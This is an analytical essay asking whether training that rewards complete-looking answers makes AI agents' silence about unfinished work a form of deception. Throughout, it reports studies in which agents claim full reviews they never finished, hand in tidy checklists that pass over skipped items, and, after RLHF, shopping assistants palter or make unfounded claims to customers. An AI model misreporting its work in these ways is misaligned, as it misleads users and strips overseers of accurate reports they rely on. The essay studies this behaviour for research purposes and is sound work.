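# Whether Training That Rewards Apparent Completeness Makes AI Omissions Purposive

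## Unflagged omissions and three meanings of "purposive"

An AI model's answer contains an unflagged omission when it leaves out something relevant but its wording or form implies that nothing is missing. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers, and a scorer can usually judge how complete an answer looks more easily than how complete it is. If complete-looking answers earned higher scores, that training history helps explain the omissions. Theories of deception differ on whether such a history makes the omissions purposive.

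Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, opening files and running programs) to check 40 supplier contracts for a risky clause. The agent opens 34 of them and hands in a tidy list with a tick mark and a short comment beside each one. Neither the list nor the accompanying message mentions the other six. The manager who reads it assumes the agent checked all 40.

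The contracts are invented, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review jobs of at least 100 files each, small enough for the models to take in whole, and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted the gap in 19.6% of those incomplete runs, did not mention it in 27.5%, and explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8%. The researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to everyday work. A looser figure for everyday work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful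 Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, a category that includes much besides omissions.

### Gaps unknown, stated and passed over

Most of what a report leaves out does not need to be there. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers 5,115 agent sessions, in which the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions taken. A report that mentioned them all would have been as long as the log. The manager needs to hear about six unread contracts, but not about every file the agent opened.

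A model may not know about a gap, even a relevant one. If a fault in the shared drive hid six contracts, so that the agent saw a folder of 34, its list would be wrong, but it would know of nothing to disclose. Smyth and colleagues found a subtler case when they gave a model a mathematical proof with one defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model certified the proof, it restated the bad step in its correct textbook form, which left no defect to report. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

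When a model states a gap, as in "I checked 34 contracts; six would not open," it is being honest about its work, even if the work is poor. In the file-review experiment, the runs that admitted incomplete coverage missed more of the planted defects (76.8%) than the runs that falsely claimed a full review (58.2%), but their readers knew not to rely on the reviews.

The remaining case is a gap that the model doesn't mention while implying that its work is complete. The agent's context contains a record of which files it opened, but its answer does not reflect that record. Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes this pattern from long use of two Claude models on difficult tasks. The model skips the trickier parts, hands in a long list of what it did, sometimes with "nice-looking checkmarks", and typically plays down what is missing or fails to mention it.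 When asked whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers at once that it did not. The model therefore "knows" of the gap at least in the thin sense that the information can shape its answer when someone asks. It is harder to say whether the information played any part while the model was writing the list, and Greenblatt leaves that question open.

Leaving an omission unmentioned also differs from making a false statement about it. An agent that writes "all 40 checked" after checking 34 items has made a false statement, while one that hands in 34 ticks without comment has not. Models differ in which they tend to do. Among its incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 stayed silent in 54 and made a false claim in 8; Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent but made a false claim in 36. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying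 requires a statement, so "lies of omission" are not lies. The dispute about unflagged omissions is therefore about deception, since people can deceive by saying nothing.

### How scores shape a model

A language model is a large network of connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns to predict what text comes next. In post-training, they refine the model for use.

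Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida and scraps of web pages about plant-breeding treaties. A model with post-training gave the name and the dates in two sentences and stopped. Post-training adds much of what makes an answer look finished.

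Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of adding it. Developers first train the model on sample answers so that it responds to requests at all. Raters, the people who judge answers during training, then compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number in place of a human verdict. In the standard form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

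P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the list of 34 ticks scores one point above a list that discloses six unread contracts, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the ticks about 73% of the time. In the last step, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unless someone supplies the folder of contracts and the log of what the agent opened, the score can only track apparent completeness, meaning how complete the answer looks to whoever scores it.

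Reinforcement learning on task outcomes works the same way, except that an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check might test whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. For the contracts, it might compare the clauses the agent flagged with an answer key. Here, "grader" means whatever assigns the score, whether a rater, a reward model, another language model or an automatic check. Smyth and colleagues point out that training often gives one score to an entire run. Whatever the agent did on the way to a high score can then become more likely, though nobody assessed it separately.

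A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes deployed agents as running on fixed weights that developers update infrequently, if at all; the paper's own system lets an agent improve by keeping notes outside the model. There are exceptions, such as the coding-tool company Cursor, which retrains its Composer model on live interactions with users and produces a new version every five hours. But ordinarily no rater is watching when the agent writes its list for the manager, and no reward will follow. If omitting the six contracts has a purpose, that purpose must come either from training or from something going on in the model as it writes.

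### Three things "purposive" can mean

A person who calls the silence purposive may mean only that it has a standing cause and would happen again in similar conditions. The file-review results support at least this claim, since every model misled its reader in more than half of its incomplete runs, and random slips would not be so regular.

Or the person may mean that the silence has a function, as a moth's colouring has the function of hiding it from birds. This usually means a selected-effect function, which is the past effect that explains why a trait or behaviour was kept or spread. For the agent, the claim would be that training made leaving gaps unmentioned more common because it misled graders.

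The strongest claim is that the model in some way represents the manager coming to believe that all 40 contracts are checked, and leaves the six out to produce that belief.

The weakest claim does not establish either of the others, because the same list of 34 ticks can have different origins. Suppose graders in training saw only finished lists and regularly scored tidy ones above ones that showed gaps. Silence would then have spread because it hid the gaps, which supports the claim that it has a function. It would still be unclear whether the model represents the manager's beliefs at all.

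Now suppose that the training jobs were short and the agent always finished them. Every list of ticks was true, so the scores never distinguished doing the work from reporting it done. The agent then kept its habit of closing with a clean list on a longer job, where it left part of the work undone. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their results, which they call goal misgeneralisation (a model learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere). Training would still have produced the agent's silence about the unfinished work, but the habit cannot have been rewarded for misleading anyone, because it misled nobody during training.

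An agent might also aim to hide an omission even though its past training did not select for silence. Suppose it is told that the client is impatient. It reasons that the manager would be alarmed to learn of six unread contracts, so it doesn't mention them, in order to make her think the job is complete.

A reader who had only the three lists could not tell these agents apart, even with the published rates. Smyth and colleagues chose a criterion that needs no inference about intent, and they say that testing whether training pressure causes the behaviour was outside the scope of their study. Greenblatt suspects a jumble of drives and heuristics that did well in training, more than a single coherent aim, but calls the idea speculative.

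### Deceiving someone and causing an error

The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. He believed this, but he was wrong. In 1997 he wrote that he had deceived his son, in the dictionary sense of causing someone to believe something false. In that sense, every honest mistake passed on to someone else is a deception, and so is the list from the agent that couldn't see six contracts on its shared drive.

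Theories of deception generally do not go that far. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, require any acceptable account to distinguish deception from error, and call this the Error Condition. Mele's remark is a useful test, because an account that classes it as deception is too broad. Requiring that the misleading be regular does not help an account meet the condition. A faulty drive that hid the same six contracts from every agent would mislead every manager who relied on the result, but the omission would still be an error.

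Accounts of human deception usually meet the condition by requiring an intention to mislead, which Mele did not have. Artiga and Paternotte object that this requirement excludes cases that biologists and ordinary speakers count as deception. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond, presumably without intending anyone to believe anything. The usual accounts therefore need the intention to distinguish deception from error, but requiring it excludes the fireflies. An AI agent fits neither the human case nor the firefly case well, because it writes fluently about its work as a person would, but nobody has settled whether it has intentions.

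There are three competing positions on the agent's silence. The functional account, which Artiga and Paternotte propose for both animals and people, counts behaviour as deceptive when its function is to mislead and it does mislead, whatever anyone intended. On the represented-aim account, the omission is purposive only if the model represents the false impression and omits information in order to produce it. This applies to machines the traditional view of deception, which Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, describes roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The third position attributes no purpose to the model. In Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, the computer scientist James Hendler says an AI system "has no desires or intentions", and Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin attributes what looks like holding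 back to the system's design and the limits people set in training.

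## How rewarding apparent completeness increases silence about gaps

The three positions disagree about what to call the agent's silence, but they can all accept the same account of how training makes it more common. On this account, graders score complete-looking reports higher, and the training procedure makes high-scoring reports more likely. The procedure can be described with exact mathematics, but whether graders score this way is an empirical question. There is much stronger evidence that they penalize expressions of doubt than that they penalize admissions of unfinished work.

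### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose that during training the agent writes two reports on the contract job, both based on the same 34 contracts. One ends with a note that six files would not open and remain unchecked, and the other leaves the note out. A rater who has neither the folder nor the log slightly prefers the report without the note, and the reward model learns that preference.

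When developers train the main model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone can drift into text that scores well and is useless. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write π0 for the starting model's probabilities, π for the trained model's, r for the reward and β for the price of moving. Training then looks for the π with the highest value of

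average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

and the best possible π, written π*, gives each answer y a probability of

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Say the agent starts out disclosing its gaps more often than not, and the silent report scores 0.8 against 0.5 for the honest one. With β = 0.1:

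| Report | Starting probability | Reward | π0 · exp(r/β) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the gap | 0.7 | 0.5 | 103.9 | 10.4% |
| Silent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 894.3 | 89.6% |

Training raises the rate of silence from 30% to about 90%. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Dividing one row by the other shows that training multiplies the odds of silence by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which raises them from 3:7 to 8.6:1.

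A reward gap of 0.3 is small. In the standard reward model, it means that raters choose the silent report 57% of the time. Training turns a preference that a casual observer might not notice in the raters into a nearly fixed habit in the model. The size of the effect depends on β. Silence would rise only to 37% at β = 1, but would pass 99% at β = 0.05. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained against a language-model judge. When the judge wrongly rejected good answers in a consistent pattern, the trained model turned the judge's tendency into a rule. A grader's tendency to mark down honest disclosures would be such a pattern.

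*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same expression, although its β is the inverse of the one used here. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but the paper's main theorem holds for any behaviour that can be present or absent in an answer. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, it is positively correlated with the exponential factor. Training of this kind therefore amplifies what the starting model already does. If only one report in a thousand were silent about gaps before training, the rewards in the table would raise that share to just 2%. Training can also make silence less common even when most raters prefer the silent report, because a few comparisons that it loses heavily can outweigh many that it wins narrowly.

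The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has, so Shapira and colleagues tested its prediction on publicly available reward models. They took questions in which the user states or implies a mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with these models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As predicted, when the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on questions where it had scored higher and rarer on those where correction had scored higher.

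The calculation uses only the starting probabilities, the scores and the penalty for moving away from those probabilities, not any belief about the rater. The rater's ignorance of the six contracts helps to explain why the silent report scores 0.8, but the agent need not represent that ignorance for the odds to shift. An agent that ends up silent 90% of the time might have learned what raters would conclude from its list, or it might equally have become less likely to write a certain kind of closing sentence.

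*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory in which the model does have such a belief. It treats an AI system as an agent that holds a simplified picture of how its feedback works, revises that picture to fit the feedback it receives, and then chooses whatever looks best according to it. If the agent cannot distinguish approval from accuracy within that picture, agreeing with mistaken users can become a stable policy. But the belief is an assumption of the theory. The simpler calculation also leads to more silence, so a rise in silence after training is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

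### What raters and reward models favour

The calculation assumed that the silent report scores higher. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) asserts more generally that human raters prefer comprehensive, polished answers and penalise ones that admit uncertainty, but the paper is a philosophical argument with no new data on raters. Other researchers have measured the preference, mostly by adding a hedge to an answer and seeing how its score changes.

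The most thorough recent test is in *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026). They tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking, on answers such as "The answer is 12" with and without the prefix "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answers lowered the rate at which the models picked them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one in nearly three-quarters of cases.

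The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On the mathematics questions that the leading model got wrong, where doubt was most appropriate, it still favoured the plain version every time. One exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options.

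Fein and colleagues also removed most of the penalty by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones and subtracting it. The average penalty for a hedge was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The bias is therefore an avoidable result of learning from preferences. *One Bias After Another* does not cover how much of the bias a language model picks up when developers train it against such a reward model.

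*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) covers that link, though with older models. Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, whereas the corresponding models without it used more hedges. The scores from a reward model are more relevant to silence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an emphatic phrase 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The researchers had expected human raters to favour emphatic certainty, but the raters' choices showed only a bias against hedges. On these figures, the highest-scoring answer is one that raises no question about its own reliability, such as a bare list of ticks.

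*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a different ranking when it attached explicit confidence ratings to answers. Every reward model it tested favoured high ratings, to varying degrees. Stating certainty can evidently raise a score in one format and lower it in another, but in both studies expressing doubt lowered the score.

An experiment with 210 people shows why honest raters might give the more useful message a lower score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) used records of a puzzle game in which one player gives instructions without seeing the board and another places the pieces. Participants read the second player's message and judged whether the move was right. When the message was generic, they rated its correctness at 77.6 out of 100 on average and accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves. When it was hedged, the average rating fell to 56.1 and they accepted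 36.4% of the wrong moves, close to the 30.1% accepted by participants who could see the board. A training procedure that used those correctness ratings as its reward would favour the generic message, even though it led people to accept far more of the wrong moves.

Results from other studies of readers are more mixed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an experiment on science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. In a study of answers to search queries, first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the model and their willingness to act on its answers. People also differ in how much they want to hear about uncertainty, so who the raters are could matter.

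Raters also respond to layout and tone. The operators of *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where the public compares chatbot answers, warn that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. Reward models follow people fairly closely on tidy structure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they differed from people by about 15% on structured answers but by more than 50% on vague or jargon-filled ones, which they favoured far more than people did. Part of the bias towards answers that merely look good therefore comes from the reward model rather than from raters.

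Length is a poor proxy for apparent completeness. An older reward model in the study by Fein and colleagues favoured padded answers. Developers had trained the newer ones on data selected to remove that preference, and these models overcorrected. When the researchers expanded correct solutions to more than twice their length, the Allen Institute's model picked them over wrong ones 56.2% of the time, down from 81.2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting a reward model for one bias can redirect training pressure onto another.

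Automatic graders can create similar incentives even when human taste plays no part. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) notes that grading answers only as right or wrong treats an admission of uncertainty as an error. Suppose one contract in ten contains the risky clause and an answer key gives a point for each correct verdict. Marking the six unread contracts as safe scores 5.4 points on average, while reporting them as unchecked scores nothing. This rewards the agent for inventing verdicts, which is worse than leaving the contracts off the list. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward meant to encourage accuracy and found that it rose with every supported claim, relevant or not, so adding filler raised the score.

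All the tests with hedges leave a gap in the argument, because hedging is different from admitting missing work. "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on a whole answer, often without telling the reader anything specific. "Six files would not open" is precise, and a careful rater might reward it as a sign of diligence. But it also tells the rater that the job is unfinished, which a silent report does not. Raters without access to the files probably hold that against the report at least sometimes, but the penalty could be quite different from 22.6 points.

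### An early experiment and its repair

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines how RLHF affects the gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people. Human subjects had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these subjects but no better at the tasks. On the programming problems, they learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluator had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

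*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a time the obvious experiment to cite for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it now carries less weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story on the story questions. The model in training was given a version cut so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, it did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Because the reward model could not reward correctness and the model in training could rarely work out the correct answer, training mainly taught it to argue persuasively.

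Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. They also trained the newer model on the shortened stories. It did little better than guessing, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of several settings and did not repeat the part with human subjects. They doubt that the original experiment measured how strongly the incentive to mislead operates in normal training, but they do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates that incentive.

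The flawed setup is still relevant here, because a reward model that scores an argument without seeing the story is in much the same position as a rater who scores a ticked checklist without seeing the folder. The repair suggests that developers can avoid some of the damage by giving the grader the source material.

### A shop assistant before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines this in more detail. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the main experiment, a customer in a simulated shop wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices of three options. The AI assistant has a catalogue entry for each option, which may be incomplete. In the cheapest option's entry, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it unspecified. They ran the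 resulting 3,600 scenarios on two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. A separate language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer about the feature.

The results for Llama-3-8b, in percent of answers before and after RLHF, were:

| Catalogue entry | Assistant claims the feature is present | Assistant leaves it unspecified or uncertain | Assistant claims it is absent |
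|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Before RLHF, the assistant usually left the matter open when the catalogue didn't say whether a product had a feature. Afterwards, it nearly always told the customer that the product had the feature, and it made the same claim in two-thirds of cases where the catalogue said the feature was absent. Llama-2-7b changed in the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones. In the earlier formula, the rise from 20.9% to 84.5% multiplies the odds by about 21. This is close to the worked example's factor of 20 only by coincidence, and the percentages average over many different scenarios, but the result shows that the rewards invented for that example were not unrealistically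 large.

Liang and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that the odds increased more for blanks than for features known to be absent. So the trained model's claims still depended somewhat on the catalogue. The association between entry and claim fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

To test whether training had damaged the model's knowledge of the catalogue, the researchers asked it in a multiple-choice question whether the product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a measure of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to customers. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs, or consistently invert them as a systematic liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 and changed the measured beliefs far less than the claims.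 Liang and colleagues concluded that the model's commitment to reporting the truth had declined more than its knowledge of the truth.

These are beliefs about the product, and the researchers did not ask what the model expected the customer to think. The result therefore fits both an assistant that is working to create a false impression and one that has learned to answer questions about features with good news. *Machine Bullshit* also acknowledges that probabilities on a multiple-choice answer are a rough guide to what information a model uses when it writes freely.

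### Unfounded claims and omissions in the shop

The figures in the table are about assertions. If the catalogue does not specify a feature and the assistant tells the customer that the product has it, the assistant has made an unfounded claim. It has also left out that the entry is blank, but the customer's false belief comes from the claim. The classification could not have identified a simple omission, because an answer that never mentioned the feature would most naturally fall into the middle column, along with answers that admitted not knowing, and that column shrank.

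A second analysis, which covers omissions, used a language model to check for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with selected truths. All four became more common in the shop after RLHF. Paltering rose the most, by 57.8 points, followed by unverified claims at 55.6, empty rhetoric at 39.8 and weasel words at 26.8. User satisfaction also improved, with more than 80% of answers earning the top rating. The changes were much smaller outside the shop, where paltering rose by 7.9 points in a set of scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and by 4.1 points on political questions.

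One customer in the shop needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three options had one, but the catalogue did not specify the filter type of option B, the cheapest. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two suitable models and correctly identified the cheaper one, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended option B at $268 as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its price and convenience, and called the $302 model another great option. It did not mention that B's filter type was unknown or that the $302 model definitely had a HEPA filter. This is an unflagged omission, like the list of 34 ticks. It differs from the assistant's answer to a customer who wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, which plainly asserted that all three models had the button, though the catalogue was blank for one. To detect the omission, the vacuum customer would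 have to notice what was missing.

After RLHF, paltering was also the kind of talk that harmed customers most. The researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the value customers got from their decisions, holding the other three constant. Before RLHF, paltering (−0.49) and unverified claims (−0.58) did about equal harm. Afterwards, the estimate for paltering was −0.89, while the one for unverified claims had barely changed, at −0.53. Since this is a regression on whatever answers the models happened to give, paltering may have appeared more often in scenarios where customers had more to lose. Still, the trained model's omissions and half-truths were associated with worse decisions than its unsupported claims were.

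The instructions to the judging model define paltering as statements that are technically true "but intentionally omit key context or details". The judge had only the text, so it could not observe intention. A high count of paltering is therefore not evidence that the assistant meant to mislead. At most, it shows that another model classified the assistant's answers as intentionally misleading.

People also found the label hard to apply. Liang and colleagues had ten participants judge each of 30 scenarios for each kind of talk. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. It was 0.11 for paltering. The judging model matched the majority on paltering in 70% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the participants agreed. But the scenarios came from the collection of 100 assistants, not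 from the shop, where the large increase occurred.

The shop experiment also has limits as a model of other training. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the reward was the customer's immediate satisfaction. Developers who pay trained raters to check answers against sources use a different signal, which could produce much milder results. Prompting can also increase such talk without any training. When the researchers told models to serve an institution's interests alongside the user's, all four kinds increased, with paltering up 9.7 points in GPT-4o-mini, although its weights had not changed.

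A smaller analysis in *Machine Bullshit* comes closest to measuring silence. In scenarios where the assistant knew of a specific drawback, such as a fund's high risk, the researchers compared whether it disclosed the drawback with whether it believed the drawback was real. The two were almost unrelated in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with index values of 0.952 and 0.987. However, a low correlation is easy to get here because the prompt states the drawback and the models' beliefs may have varied little. The analysis also cannot attribute the models' silence to training, because the researchers had no versions of these two models from before RLHF to compare. The evidence that RLHF increased omissions therefore comes from the paltering counts, and it is much weaker than the study's evidence about unfounded claims.

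## The case that selection gives an omission a purpose

The paltering counts suggest that RLHF made the shop assistant leave out more. Concluding from this that the omissions have a purpose also requires a theory in which a behaviour's history determines what it is for. Philosophers of biology developed such a theory for zebras, fireflies and nerve cells, but extending it to RLHF is an inference they do not make themselves.

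### Functions that come from selection

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, illustrates the theory of selected-effect functions with a zebra's stripes, which seem to deter biting flies and also entertain people on safari. If striped zebras left more offspring because flies avoided them, then deterring flies is a function of the stripes, but entertaining tourists is not, however reliably the stripes do it.

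The theory's main appeal is that it separates functions from accidental benefits. A nose helps a person breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing helps explain why people have noses. The theory also allows something to keep a function it can no longer perform, as a broken arm does. Similarly, a report that leaves something out could have the function of misleading even if a manager notices the omission.

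Processes other than natural selection might also create functions. An animal in a cage may run, jump or press a lever, and if only the lever brings food, it presses the lever more and more. Many selected-effect theorists think that pressing the lever thereby acquires a function within the animal's lifetime. This process looks like reinforcement learning. One difficulty with this view is that a lever press is not obviously a copy of an earlier press, whereas zebras inherit their stripes through copies of their parents' genes.

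Garson's generalised theory does not require copying. A trait can gain a function by reproducing more than its rivals or by outlasting them. His main example is the synapse, the connection through which a nerve cell acts on another cell. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. These synapses compete, and two weeks later only one is left on each fibre. On Garson's theory, the function of the surviving synapse is whatever it did that made it outlast the others.

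Garson's argument for this extension applies only to people who accept the selected-effect theory for the usual reasons. He holds that those reasons also support his version, because it too separates function from accident and explains why a trait is there. He also intends it as a theory of biological functions, not of artefacts, and a language model is an artefact. The functions of artefacts usually come from their designers' intentions, and presumably no developer intended an agent to keep quiet about unread contracts. A defender of the AI argument can reason as Garson does and ask why it should matter whether the selection happens in a nervous system or on a computer. The question is fair, but it takes the theory beyond the cases Garson defends.

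### A definition of deception that covers silence

Artiga and Paternotte base their functional account of deception on functions of this kind. Under their full definition, a deceptive state must have the function of putting someone in a misinformative state or keeping them from acquiring some piece of information, and it must actually misinform someone.

On this account, a thing's function is the reason it exists, which can be either an intention or a process of selection. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with an intern, his sentence had the function of misleading because he meant it to mislead. A fiddler crab that has lost a claw grows a weaker one that looks much the same, and displaying it has the function of misleading rivals because of the crab's evolutionary history. This definition excludes errors. If a capuchin monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives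 an alarm call, it misleads the others, but misleading is not the call's function, since alarm calls exist because they were usually right.

The clause about failing to acquire information matters for omissions because a definition that required a false signal would exclude the agent's list, whose 34 ticks are all true. Animals can also withhold information without signalling anything false. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but an individual may keep quiet if the others are unlikely to discover the food themselves. On the same reading, it would be enough that the list kept the manager from learning about six contracts, whether or not she formed a false belief. But the second condition mentions only misinformation, so it is doubtful whether ignorance alone is enough.

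Artiga and Paternotte also leave out a requirement that biologists often include, that deception must benefit the deceiver and harm the victim. People tell lies that leave them worse off and help the person they lie to, and these are still lies. Leaving out the requirement also means their account can be applied to AI without deciding whether a model can benefit from anything.

The definition does require a trait to have a history. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal. They class this as something like a collective error, because the misleading effect did not bring the trait about. But they accept that a trait's recent history can give it a function, even if the trait is unstable or never spreads to the whole population. In the earlier worked example, the agent left its gaps unmentioned 30% of the time before RLHF. Those omissions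 would resemble the mutation. The additional omissions after training could have a function, even though the reports might be identical word for word.

### Result and function

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić calls the functional analysis currently the best theory of deception, partly because accounts based on signals cannot explain deceivers that send no signal at all. He has also worked out a version for people, in which a deceptive behaviour meets four conditions:

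1. It has a result, usually one that benefits whoever behaves in this way.
2. It produces that result by misleading.
3. Its function is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has that function, it contributes to misleading someone.

Only the last two conditions make the behaviour deceptive, while the others explain why anyone would do it. For example, a swindler who invents an inheritance to collect a small fee still gets the money if the victim sees through the story and pays out of pity, but he hasn't deceived anyone.

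The female *Photuris* firefly's false mating flash shows how much a signal's result and function can differ. On this analysis, the meal is the result and misleading is the function. She signals because signalling brings food, not in order to mislead, and she need not represent the male's mistake at all. But only a misleading signal will lure the male, which explains why she sends that one.

People can be in the same position. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils because large pupils were considered beautiful. Later research suggests that men find them attractive because pupils widen with sexual arousal. If so, the women got the admiration they wanted by unknowingly giving a false impression of arousal. Krstić counts this as deception without an intention to deceive.

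For the contract agent, the high score would correspond to the meal. If silence earned that score by misleading graders, then its function is to mislead, even if the agent represents neither the score nor the graders' mistake. The analysis also explains how silence that acquired this function with graders could have the same function with the manager. A hog-nosed snake plays dead to deter predators, but it may also fool an animal that would never have eaten it. This still counts as deception, because the function of playing dead is to mislead, whether or not the animal misled is a predator.

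It is less clear which effect in the chain should count as the function. When the agent leaves out the note, its list looks complete, so the grader believes the job is done and gives the list a high score. Garson says the function of the animal's lever-pressing is to produce the reward, which would make producing the high score the function of the omission. Krstić uses a later rule of Garson's, under which a function is the first effect in the chain, so a heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a result. Applied strictly, this rule would make looking complete the function and misleading the grader one of its results. Krstić evidently does not apply it so strictly, since he says the function of playing dead is to mislead, not merely to look dead. But the difference matters more for a report than for a snake, because a report that looks complete may well be complete, whereas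 a living snake that looks dead always gives a false impression.

### The argument premise by premise

With these theories in place, the argument about AI omissions runs as follows:

1. In training, graders scored reports with unmentioned gaps above reports that stated their gaps. (Empirical)
2. They did so because the silence misled them about how much work the model had done. (Empirical)
3. Training kept and spread the silence for that reason. (Empirical)
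4. When a process of selection keeps a behaviour because of an effect, producing that effect is the behaviour's function. (Philosophical)
5. Therefore, the silence has the function of misleading.

If the silence then also misleads the manager, it is deceptive on the functional account.

Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns hedges, and even a clear preference for silent reports would not show that the graders were misled. A reward model might mark down the words "remain unchecked" wherever they occur, without detecting how much of the job is done. The silent report would then score higher without deceiving its grader. The hedging results suggest this explanation, because the reward models penalised expressions of doubt almost regardless of whether they could identify the right answer.

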